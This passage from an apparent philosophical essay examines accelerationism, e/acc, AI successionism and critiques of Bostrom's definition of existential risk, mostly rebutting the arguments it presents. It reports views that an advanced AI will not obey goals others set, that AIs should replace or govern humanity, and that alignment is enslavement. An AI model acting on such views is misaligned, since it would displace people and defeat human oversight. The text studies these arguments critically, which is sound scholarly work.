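4. An advanced intelligence can examine and alter itself, so it will not obey a goal that somebody else gave it. It will come to value its own increasing intelligence.

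If this is right, judging such a mind by human values would be like judging humans by the values of apes. Land calls the pursuit of ordinary human aims "monkey business".

### From means to ends

Land's first step shows that an AI that wants paperclips would try to grow, perhaps for a very long time, but not that it would value growth for its own sake. It would want energy and intelligence only while they helped it make more paperclips, just as a person driving to Rome wants petrol only to get there.

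Bostrom's paper also gives a reason to doubt the change that Land expects. If an AI replaced its goal of making paperclips with the goal of becoming more intelligent, there would probably be fewer paperclips in the future. The AI can foresee this, so its original goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal to win the trust of others or to save memory. He also thinks humans often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. None of these exceptions implies that agents would naturally come to adopt growth as their goal.

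Pollack finds the second step plausible, at least on a purely naturalistic view. People may love their friends because friendship helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. But they now love their friends for their own sake, and many use contraception to avoid having children at all. If means can become ends in this way, nature has already produced many final values, including the ones Land dismisses as monkey business. This is evidence against Land's conclusion that survival, efficiency, resources and creativity are the only real purposes.

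Pollack calls the third step a statement of faith, since Land cannot know that nobody will find a purpose beyond nature. Pollack adds that if no such purpose exists, he may choose any goal he likes, such as the health and happiness of human societies.

Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research centre founded by Yudkowsky, has more sympathy for the fourth step. She points out that a rabbit has no preferences about how to arrange the stars, because it cannot think about them. People also have to think before they can want anything definite for the distant future, and the thinking may change what they value. Here she sides with Land against people who treat human values as a finished list. But she doubts he has shown that a paperclip-maker is impossible, since a mind that kept its goals separate from its beliefs might learn a lot without changing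 what it wanted. In a later essay she defends a middle position, "obliqueness", which holds that intelligence and values are neither independent, as Bostrom claims, nor bound to end up where Land expects.

Land tries to rule out such a position with a thought experiment about a pill that greatly increases intelligence but may alter the taker's values in unpredictable ways. He asks whether we trust anything above intelligence to tell us what is right, and argues that refusing the pill is self-contradictory because only thinking could justify the refusal. But someone can trust thinking and still distrust a particular drug. Careful reasoning would probably lead her to study its effects first, take a smaller dose or look for a safer way to become more intelligent.

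Land's remaining argument is that minds devoted to their own intelligence will defeat the others. But a mind with a different final goal could also put nearly everything into growth and postpone its other plans. Taylor expects a paperclip-maker and an AI with human-friendly values to act much alike for perhaps millions of years, gathering energy and sending probes across the galaxy, before they use those resources differently. An AI that postponed making paperclips would have little competitive disadvantage in the meantime.

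Even if growth for its own sake eventually wins, that would not make it good. Land looks forward to that outcome, but Bostrom counts almost the same one, in which minds devoted to growth crowd out his "hobbyists", as an existential catastrophe. They could agree completely about what will happen and still disagree about its value. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani similarly objects that Land treats a supposed destiny as a justification, and he refuses to be polite about a position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

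### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records that some of his peers were enthusiastic, others critical and many baffled. Journalists later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In a discussion that diyhpl.us transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that the founders met in online conversations about the meaning of life and bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

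Beff set out the theory behind the name that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter supplied with energy can rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more of it. Beff concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, and turns it into entropy. On this view, life does this well because it copies itself, and intelligence does it better because it finds new sources of energy. Beff describes firms and states as larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whichever of these organisms civilisation finds most useful. Beff therefore argues that effective accelerationists should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and more intelligent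 civilisations.

The theorem behind this physics supports much less. In a simple form, it compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*),

where Δ*S* is the entropy that the process produces and *k* is a constant of nature. When an egg breaks, it produces so much entropy that nobody will ever see it reassemble itself. But this compares the breaking of an egg only with its reversal, not with every other thing that might have happened to the egg. England's suggestion that matter can adapt to its energy supply is a further hypothesis, and it does not imply that the universe is heading for superintelligence.

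A preference for entropy does not favour intelligence either. A forest fire disperses energy much faster than a forest, and a nuclear war would disperse a great deal within hours. Beff could reply that a civilisation spread across many stars would eventually use far more energy than any fire. That may be true, but the civilisation would have to survive long enough to spread that far, so Beff would have as much reason as Bostrom to worry about extinction. Taylor thinks Land has a better starting point in "extropy", the word Bell had coined for the Extropians. Land uses it to mean a local reduction in entropy, which living things and working machines achieve.

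Beff also makes a more practical argument, similar to Hayek's case for markets, that societies are too complicated for officials to predict and so do better by trying many things than by following a central plan. He supports this with a theorem of the biologist R. A. Fisher, which holds that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster the more fitness varies within it. He extends the theorem to companies and technologies, and concludes that heavy regulation slows progress by suppressing variety.

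This is a fair warning against rules that impose one design on everybody. But fitness in Fisher's sense means leaving more descendants, which a harmful virus may do very well, so rising fitness does not guarantee that anything is improving for people. An AI that killed everyone would also end human variety, and one that took over every market would nearly end economic variety. Someone who values experiment should therefore want to prevent both.

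### The will of the universe

One reader replied to Beff's post with a story about a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. Instead, he explains that the universe wills her death because younger creatures can use the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body. The doctor is right about the chemistry, but he has given no reason to let her die.

Hume noticed that writers often pass from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. Beff's argument has this gap. Beff concludes that people should hasten a certain future because the universe tends towards it. That follows only if people should promote whatever the universe tends towards, which hardly anyone believes. Physicists expect the universe to run out of usable energy eventually, but few, if any, think people have a duty to bring that day closer.

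*What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a forum discussion, includes the claim that supporters answer this objection by changing the subject, saying it is pointless to fight the universe because the universe will win. But medicine is worth having even though everyone eventually dies. If the future Beff wants is inevitable, it does not need a movement to promote it. If people can prevent or delay it, they need to know whether it would be good, and they cannot learn that from the laws of physics.

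Beff might have a better reply, because he does not seem to value entropy for its own sake. He wants to spread "the light of consciousness/intelligence" beyond the Earth. According to a commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, he has said that a world with less consciousness would be less valuable than one with more, and the commenter therefore considers it a smear to say that he would accept an AI that killed everyone. On this reading, Beff values consciousness and uses physics only to predict that acceleration will produce more of it.

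This gives Beff an intelligible moral view, but it depends on a doubtful forecast. He tells readers not to worry about highly intelligent "zombies", machines with no experience, because conscious minds will have an evolutionary advantage over them. He bases this on the conjecture that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain level. Nobody knows whether that is true. If it is false, competition could fill the galaxy with efficient machines that experience nothing, which would be a disaster by Beff's own standard.

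He also contrasts e/acc with transhumanism, saying that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The contrast is mistaken, since most transhumanists think minds could run on other materials. Beff differs from them more in what he says about people. He calls himself a post-humanist, meaning that he thinks intelligence must leave biology behind to reach the stars, and he compares concern for the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But astronomers gave up that belief because of observations of the planets, and no such observation could show that human lives matter less.

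### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, an American investor who co-founded the browser company Netscape, brought these ideas to a much larger audience with his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. In one passage he paraphrases Marinetti's statement that poetry must be a violent attack on unknown forces, replacing "poetry" with "technology". He credits the line only to a manifesto from another time and place, but he names Marinetti, along with Land and Beff Jezos, in a list of "patron saints" at the end.

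Andreessen's change of Marinetti's "poetry" to "technology" matters because a violent technology could kill people who never chose to have anything to do with it, whereas a violent poem might upset its readers. Andreessen also leaves out Marinetti's praise of war and scorn for women. He borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but insists that the machine works for people, whereas Land thinks people are only its temporary hosts.

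Andreessen also lists "existential risk" among the ideas he regards as enemies, along with the precautionary principle, sustainability and tech ethics. He says that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Patients may die while a useful treatment is delayed, but an AI that caused a catastrophe would also kill people, and anyone who counts the first group of deaths has to estimate the second. Calling existential risk an enemy does not show that a catastrophe is unlikely, and Andreessen's own aim of serving people gives him a reason to find out how likely it is.

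More's proactionary principle requires this fuller comparison. In November 2024, More used his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, to announce a blog essay on effective accelerationism. The movement's goal of expanding intelligence resembles his 1990 definition of transhumanism. But he wanted "life-promoting" values to guide the process, while Beff's notes base their direction on thermodynamics.

At least one veteran of the Extropians' mailing lists regards effective accelerationism (e/acc) as a continuation of what members discussed there, from nanotechnology to settling space. He writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that he has found no reason not to call himself an e/acc. He shares the movement's libertarian politics but says he is more moderate in practice.

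### Speed for people or for its own sake

People who call themselves accelerationists can want very different things. In *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant says that most supporters simply like new technology, expect it to make life longer and better, and see banning AI as similar to banning penicillin. Another replies that many supporters speak openly of AI as humanity's successor. Neither gives figures, but both kinds of supporter clearly exist.

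While AI is curing diseases, they will agree about almost everything. Their values come apart if an AI might kill everyone and then go on growing by itself:

| View | What matters | If AI killed everyone and kept growing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for people | Longer and better human lives | A complete failure |
| Beff | More conscious intelligence | Depends on how much consciousness the AI had |
| Land | Intelligence that increases itself | The process would have succeeded |

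Those who favour speed for people's sake think an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely, or at least that the lives saved will far outnumber the lives at risk. If they saw evidence that AI was more dangerous than they had believed, their own values would give them a reason to slow down. Their disagreement with safety advocates is therefore largely the one between More and Yudkowsky, about how likely disaster is and how far people can trust governments to prevent it.

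The same evidence would not change Land's view, because he never claimed that the process would be good for people. Beff's position is less settled. He could grant that human lives have value because people are conscious, and then ask whether an AI would add enough consciousness to make up for losing them. The AI might add enough even if it killed eight billion people who wanted to live. To object to the killing even then, he would have to say that people matter as individuals with their own lives and wishes, not only for how much consciousness they add to the universe.

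## Whether artificial successors should replace humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity. Land welcomes that outcome however it comes about, but other successionists do not want anyone to be killed for it. In one proposal, people have fewer children in each generation until no humans are left, and machines with better lives replace them. Since such a proposal involves no killing, its critics have to explain why a peaceful end to humanity would be bad.

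### Enhancement, succession and handover

Enhancement changes people who already exist, or their descendants, while succession puts newly made minds in their place. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, draws this line between posthumans who are transformed versions of human beings and artificial minds that engineers build from scratch. Torres also asks what would happen to everyone else. On the "coexistence view", ordinary humans live on beside the posthumans. On the "replacement view", they die out. Combining the two distinctions gives four possibilities:

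| | Ordinary humans remain | Ordinary humans disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Posthumans are transformed people | Some people enhance themselves and others decline | Everyone's descendants become posthuman |
| Posthumans are newly made minds | People and conscious machines share the world | Machines inherit it, as successionists propose |

Torres doubts that coexistence would last, because posthumans could find other uses for the resources that humans consume. People who hope for coexistence can share that worry and look for ways to protect humans.

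Uploading is hard to place in the table because it could be enhancement or succession, depending on what makes someone the same person. If a copy of your mind on a computer would be you, a world of uploads is a world of transformed people. Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that the copy would not be you. A program can run in France and in China at once, and if both copies were you and one died, you would be both alive and dead. If Torres is right, a humanity that uploaded itself would have died out and left successors who remembered being human. Transhumanists who think a mind consists in what its parts do can answer that an upload preserves everything worth preserving, even if copying makes it hard to say which copy is you.

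People can also lose control of the future without dying out. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes "handover", in which people survive in comfort but an AI decides where civilisation goes. Teslo attributes a version of this to the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it shared their aims. She asks how anyone could establish that, and at what point most of humanity would get to consent. Handover does not require replacing humanity, but it requires the same trust that successionists ask for in an artificial mind's judgement about what is good.

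### The dispute in public

Technologists have argued about succession for years, at first mostly in private. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel recalls that in 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. She also reports on an invitation-only symposium that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended in New York in September 2025. One researcher from a large AI company told her he could accept the end of humanity because AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

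The investor Peter Thiel brought the question to a wider audience in June 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. In Torres's transcription, Thiel hesitated and said the question contained many others, then answered "Yes" when Douthat asked again. He then said that he wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, and that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program that simulates him. His full answer is transhumanist, and nothing in it suggests that he wants machines to replace people.

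Musk's position is less clear. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post along with reactions from the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Dean Ball of OpenAI, all of whom took Musk to be endorsing a successor to humanity. Musk did not write that humans should disappear. But in 2014 he had written that he hoped humans were not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence, and he now described the same role as a success. Teslo concludes that he seems to have accepted the possibility.

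Nobody has measured how common successionism is. Samuel says it is not a fringe view, but she was writing about a gathering whose guests the organiser had chosen for their sympathies. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. Teslo, after three weeks in San Francisco, thought the position neither popular nor common. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, repeats the author David A. Price's name for successionists, "cheerful apocalyptics". Torres cites Samuel's article and a Substack article by Häggström as a sign that the term "successionism" is spreading.

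### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the position its most familiar image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which described intelligent machines as humanity's children. He expected them to work for people at first and later to seek their own fortunes, while humanity faded away like an ageing parent. He thought they would inherit human culture but not human genes.

Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years as an AI researcher, argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, that AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" for whatever parts of a person shape the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. In his account, engineers now give AIs human habits and values, among them laughter, love, law and liberty, and those AIs will pass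 them on to the AIs they help to build. Since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, Hanson calls fighting AIs a huge evolutionary mistake.

He compares people who would restrain AI to someone who wants to keep everybody on Earth in case space settlers one day outnumber and attack those who stayed behind. He argues that before any settlers exist, nobody has an evolutionary reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant and not another.

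Even if Hanson is right about natural selection, it does not follow that people should do what selection favours. Beff's appeal to the will of the universe has the same gap. Couples who use contraception go against natural selection, and few people think they have made a mistake. Selection also does not favour every creature that raises another. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick raises a very different bird and leaves fewer young as a result.

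Whether an AI successor would be more like a descendant of humanity or an outsider that displaces it depends on what it inherits. A historian can understand Spartan values without sharing them, and an AI might similarly learn about love from human writing without valuing it. Hanson's argument supports only AIs that really take on the things he lists. He also thinks that a successor will have to be adaptable, and warns on The Trajectory, a podcast about posthuman intelligence, that humanity is losing its ability to adapt. But a successor might adapt by dropping much of what it inherited.

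A forum post, *Why I am not a successionist*, distinguishes a species changing over time, as when apes evolved into humans, from one species displacing another. Its example of displacement is a world in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Hanson could reply that llamas brought up in chimpanzee culture would be heirs to that culture. That might console a chimpanzee who cared mainly about the culture, but not one who had wanted children.

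### Shiller's argument from better lives

Moral philosophers have a stronger argument for succession, which does not depend on ancestry. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues as follows:

1. Engineers will be able to build minds that match human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. They will find it comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
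3. These artificial creatures could therefore have much better lives than people, and use fewer resources.
4. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity should therefore bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial successors.

Shiller supports the fourth step with the example of climate change. Most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate, even though many of the people who suffer will owe their existence to that choice, because under a different policy different couples would have had different children. He argues that if we may not choose a worse-off future population to gain a little for ourselves, it is hard to see why we may refuse a small sacrifice that would produce a much better-off one, since both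 choices determine which group will exist.

He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but not that anyone has a duty to stop having children.

Some readers will object that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. Shiller accepts that good lives may need obstacles, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery, an argument close to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. If artificial lives would be better with some hardship, engineers could include it. To those who would rather improve human beings, he replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair,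 and that improved humans would still need a great deal of food and land.

His reply about diversity concedes more. He says that if a species is worth preserving for variety's sake, a small number of humans would be enough. But if a small community takes so little to preserve, the argument no longer supports extinction, only a much smaller human population.

The fourth step also applies only if people now alive would give up comparatively little, and many of them want grandchildren or want humanity to go on. Shiller compares these attachments to bias in favour of one's own sex or race, and some may be like that. But people can want a child of their own without thinking that the child would deserve more than a machine, just as they can want one without thinking that it would deserve more than the neighbours' children.

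The principle could also justify replacing the successors. Once they could build creatures with still better lives, they would have the same reason to step aside, and so would those creatures in turn. Shiller could accept this as a series of improvements, though it would mean that nobody's descendants, human or artificial, had a secure place in the world.

Shiller admits that a sceptic may read the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. A person-affecting view would give grounds to reject the fourth step, but he thinks few philosophers believe we owe little to future generations. Doubts about machine consciousness would give grounds to reject the first step, but only until somebody resolved them.

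### Sutton and Faggella on preparing for successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, thinks people should prepare for succession because it is coming anyway. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no government or shared view that could control what everyone does, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

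Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by it, so his forecast covers enhancement as well as succession. The last step of his argument, from greater intelligence to power, is the weakest, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. A much larger gap in ability might matter more, though. Even if all four of his claims are true, they don't show that the new rulers would be good, and Sutton acknowledges that some possible outcomes are bad.

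Sutton has a separate reason to welcome artificial successors. In his view, the universe went from dust to stars, then to planets, then to life that copies itself without understanding how it works, and it is now entering an age of design. He says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommends courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

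Patel answered that kinship doesn't guarantee a good successor, since the Nazis were human and it would have been unwise to hand them the future. He also questioned Sutton's openness to change, arguing that a Russian unhappy with the tsar still had reason to ask what change the Bolsheviks intended. Patel suggested raising AIs as parents raise children, by teaching them values such as honesty and a refusal to do harm rather than planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, and added that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people.

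That condition is hard to meet, because a person can't individually refuse to live in a world where machines hold the power the way they can refuse an implant. If Sutton means it, succession would need something like the general consent that Häggström wanted for the launch of superintelligence. But Sutton's first claim is that humanity has no means of deciding such things together.

Sutton also objects to controlling AIs. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Hanson likewise equates alignment with enslavement or mind control. This is a serious objection to overriding the wishes of a machine that already has interests of its own, but a much weaker one to deciding what a new machine will want, because a mind has no wishes before somebody makes it, and its makers will influence its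 values whether they mean to or not.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, would have humanity hand control only to a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. He has named two main requirements: consciousness, and the ability to keep developing and creating new kinds of experience. At the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further and produce forms of value that humans cannot imagine, he asked, should we not let it?

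These criteria improve on Sutton's account because a machine could fail them. But meeting them does not require replacing humanity, and Faggella gives no reason why conscious machines could not spread through space while people stayed where they were. People also could not check whether a machine had created "forms of value that humans cannot imagine." Faggella's judges would face Bostrom's difficulty with posthuman goods, and they could not settle it by trying the new life themselves.

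The British astronomer Martin Rees says in Faggella's interview *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* that humanity should give way to artificial successors if they are conscious. Philosophers have no agreed test for whether a machine meets that condition.

### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky published the best-known argument against trusting unfamiliar successors in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. A powerful mind given every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Yudkowsky compares omitting one value to dialling a telephone number with nine of ten digits correct, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

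A powerful agent will give up any amount of something it does not value for a small gain in something it does. If nobody has designed it to value novelty, novelty may vanish. This undermines Shiller's second premise. He thinks the designers need to leave out human vices, but on Yudkowsky's account they would also have to put in everything that makes a life good, and nobody has a complete list.

Hanson replies that human values will change too. If our descendants in ten thousand years care about different things, a human future may be nearly as foreign to us as an artificial one. Forethought similarly argues, in an essay on handing control to AIs, that values are likely to shift dramatically over long periods whoever is in charge, so alien values are not a drawback peculiar to AI. This is a good argument against anyone who expects human values to stay as they are. But people in very different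 societies have all cared for their kin and had some sympathy for outsiders, probably because they share a biology. A machine might share none of that biology, so its values could start much further from ours than human values are likely to drift in many generations.

Fragility matters most if one agent controls everything. If many agents with different values had to bargain, none could eliminate what the others cared about. A future of many competing minds might be safer in this respect, but Bostrom found a different danger in it.

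### A rich world with nobody in it

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom considers where competition among digital minds might lead. In one scenario, minds obsessed with growth crowd out those that spend time on hobbies. In another, people upload themselves and begin to outsource parts of their thinking. An upload that is poor at arithmetic rents a better standard module, then replaces its memory for names, then its planning. Each replacement makes it more productive, and uploads that refuse fall behind. Eventually the economy may consist of specialised modules that trade with one another but no longer make up any person.

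Artificial modules that took over the work of human minds might not be conscious. The economy could go on building cities and making discoveries with no conscious being to benefit. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children.

He adds that humour, music and art may have evolved partly as displays of a healthy mind, because they are hard to fake. Digital minds could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting others inspect them. They might then have no competitive reason to sing or joke, even if they were conscious.

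Bostrom presents this as a possibility he cannot rule out. If efficient thinking turns out to require consciousness, competition would preserve it, as Beff expects. But successionists who make consciousness a condition, as Faggella and Rees do, also need some way to stop competition from removing a successor's consciousness after it takes over. Bostrom thought only a singleton, a single authority at the highest level, could control evolution in this way. Sutton wants decentralised cooperation and opposes central control, so his preferred future is the most exposed to this danger.

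### Carlsmith on fear and control

Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) offers another explanation for people's reluctance to give way to artificial successors, attributing it partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change made worse by ignorance. The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this charge in his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*.

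Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument roughly as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder, seize property or overthrow governments, and more likely to pursue values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, and concludes that only partiality towards our own group can explain the extra fear. His accusation of prejudice therefore depends on these forecasts being wrong. If a particular AI really is more likely to kill people, fearing it is no more bigoted than fearing an armed stranger who has made threats.

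Carlsmith still takes seriously the idea that people may owe AIs gentleness. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved the bears of Alaska and spent many summers among them until one killed and ate him. Treadwell's affection for creatures so unlike himself was admirable, but it did not help him predict what they would do.

He is equally critical of the wish to control the whole future. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that tiny differences in values can make a future worthless. If so, the problem may also apply to people, since their values differ too. A future that one person had perfected might look almost worthless to another, so each would have a reason to stop the other by taking control first. Someone who follows the argument this far starts to resemble the power-seeking AI that Yudkowsky fears.

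Carlsmith argues that a machine that kills everyone to make paperclips does wrong partly because it kills people and takes what is theirs, not only because paperclips are a poor goal. Neighbours with very different ideas of a good life can live together if they respect each other's boundaries. He wants people to extend this tolerance to AIs that deserve it, while defending themselves against those that do not return it. This answers both successionists and their opponents, because it gives people a right to resist displacement but not a right to decide everything forever. However, it offers little protection if the machines become so powerful that they do not need to respect anyone's boundaries.

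Faggella titled his later podcast interview with Carlsmith *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, and a successor of that kind could still include people.

### An alien success or a stagnant humanity

Suppose humanity must choose between two futures. In one, ten billion people at a time live free and healthy lives for a million years, but their science, arts and institutions never change. In the other, people peacefully stop having children and leave the world to conscious machines that spread among the stars. The machines live extremely well by their own standards, but they have nothing we would recognise as friendship, music or curiosity.

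Shiller's principle favours the machines if their well-being would be much higher than ours and living people would lose little. Faggella would also choose them, provided they kept creating new forms of value. The case is harder for Hanson. He is willing to favour descendants who differ greatly from us, but his evidence that machines are our descendants is a list of traits they inherit from us, and these machines have kept almost none of them.

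Yudkowsky would probably question whether the machines' lives should be called good. He wrote that a future free of human values would be "moral noise", without a strange beauty of its own. If he is right, calling their lives good assumes some connection with what we value, perhaps consciousness and satisfaction. Greaves needs little more, since she thinks intelligent, sentient successors might carry on what made humans special. Someone who believes that a good life must contain love or friendship would say that the machines, though content, do not flourish.

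Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk can class a contented but undeveloped humanity as an existential catastrophe, but it is less clear about a future in which machines replace humanity. That future would be a catastrophe only if it were not "desirable", and Bostrom does not specify in the definition for whom it must be desirable. His objection to replacing existing people with posthumans comes from *Transhumanist Values*, not from the definition.

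We would also have to choose without knowing whether the machines' lives were as good as they seemed. Suppose the human future is worth 1, and the machines' future is worth *V* if they flourish and nothing if they don't. If *p* is the probability that they flourish, replacement has the higher expected value when *p* × *V* is greater than 1. If *p* is 10 per cent, a future in which the machines flourish would have to be more than ten times as valuable as ours. A civilisation spread over many stars might easily be a billion times as large, so a successionist who adds up welfare could favour replacement even on very slight evidence that the machines feel anything.

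For someone unsure whether artificial successors would be conscious, waiting is the better option if humans could still change their minds. A stagnant society can build successors later, once it knows more about machine consciousness, whereas extinction is irreversible. This reason to wait disappears only if the stagnation is certain to be permanent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

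Choosing between humanity and its successors may also be unnecessary. Forethought proposes a deal in which present human values govern the nearby region of space, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. On Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster, leaving the Sun to human beings would deprive the machines of one star in ten trillion. A strict maximiser of value might still want that star, but anyone who gives even a little independent weight to the wishes of living people would let them keep it. The more space a successionist expects the machines to have, the less there is to gain from replacing humanity.

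## The charge that the definition of existential risk hides values

Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "desirable" development, so a successionist and a bioconservative could apply it to the same future and reach opposite conclusions. Several critics go further and argue that the definition already assumes an answer to what counts as desirable, and that people who present existential risk as a matter of science are promoting one idea of a good future without admitting it.

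### What it takes to hide a value

A hidden normative commitment is an undisclosed judgement about what is good or right that an argument depends on. A critic who alleges one has to show that the argument contains the judgement, that it is undisclosed, and that the conclusion fails without it.

Suppose a health ministry ranks hospitals by "performance", which it measures as the share of patients who leave alive. A hospice comes last. The measure gives weight only to survival, as its formula shows. Whether the ministry hid that value judgement depends on what it told readers. If it explained the measure on the first page, they can disagree with it but can't say the ministry misled them. Adding comfort to the measure and recalculating would show whether the ranking depends on that judgement. The hospice would rise, but a hospital with filthy operating theatres might stay near the bottom on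 any measure.

Critics of existential risk research often have good evidence for one of three claims and treat it as evidence for all three. The claims are that the definition contains a value, that someone hid that value, and that readers who reject it are given no reason to accept it. A definition can contain a value that nobody hid, and an author can state a value openly without giving those readers a reason to accept it.

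### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both worked on existential risk themselves, make the most detailed version of the charge. In *Democratising Risk* they use the name "techno-utopian approach" for the ideas on which, they argue, Bostrom and others founded the field. It consists of three beliefs:

- A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, partly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling.
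- Failing to realise that value, or losing the ability to realise it, would be an existential catastrophe.
- People have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp trace these beliefs to three philosophies. Transhumanism supplies the hope of better, posthuman lives. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total well-being they contain, implies that more such lives would be better, regardless of who lives them or when. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, people should choose the option with the best expected effects on the very distant future.

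Bostrom's definition depends on these philosophies to different degrees. Transhumanism shaped his classes of catastrophe, and in 2002 he defined most of them by what happens to posthumanity. The definition does not require total utilitarianism, because someone could find it tragic if humanity never developed, even if they saw no need for as many people as possible to exist. Bostrom uses utilitarian arithmetic to argue that preventing extinction is worth more than almost anything people could do for those now alive. A reader can therefore accept the definition without this arithmetic, or agree that future lives count but deny that any of them need to be posthuman.

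Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that individual authors fit to different degrees, much as very different countries can all be capitalist. This is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought, but it doesn't show what any one author believes. Bostrom addressed his argument about astronomical waste to utilitarians, and in 2026 he worked out what follows if only present people count, so associating him with the approach is not enough to show that he is a total utilitarian.

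Cremer and Kemp are right that the definition contains transhumanist values, but they slightly overstate their case when they write that Bostrom equates desirable futures with technological maturity. In his 2013 scheme, maturity is necessary but not sufficient for fulfilling humanity's potential.

### Declared and undeclared values

There is little evidence that Bostrom concealed any of this. The abstract of his 2002 paper mentions the need to understand the transition from a human to a "posthuman" society. In the paper, he admits what his category of bangs assumes and how much follows from his definition. He calls whether a desirable future must include the people now alive "a profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is valuable.

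Some of Bostrom's critics agree that he was open about his values. Beard and Torres (2024) divide the history of the field into three paradigms and describe the first as built on an "explicitly" transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. Torres, among the field's harshest critics, would have had every reason to say so if the values were concealed. Cremer and Kemp grant that Bostrom's explicit commitments have the advantage of transparency, because readers can more easily reject or allow for values they can see.

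The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain in *Endgame Philosophy* that Bostrom's lists and typologies let many of his assumptions go "unmarked and unargued". Bostrom's 2002 paper labels several of these assumptions, so "unmarked" is unfair. The claim that they are unargued is closer to the truth, because the paper classifies the ways of failing to reach posthumanity but gives little argument for wanting it. Bostrom made that argument in later essays, which readers of the 2002 paper may not have read.

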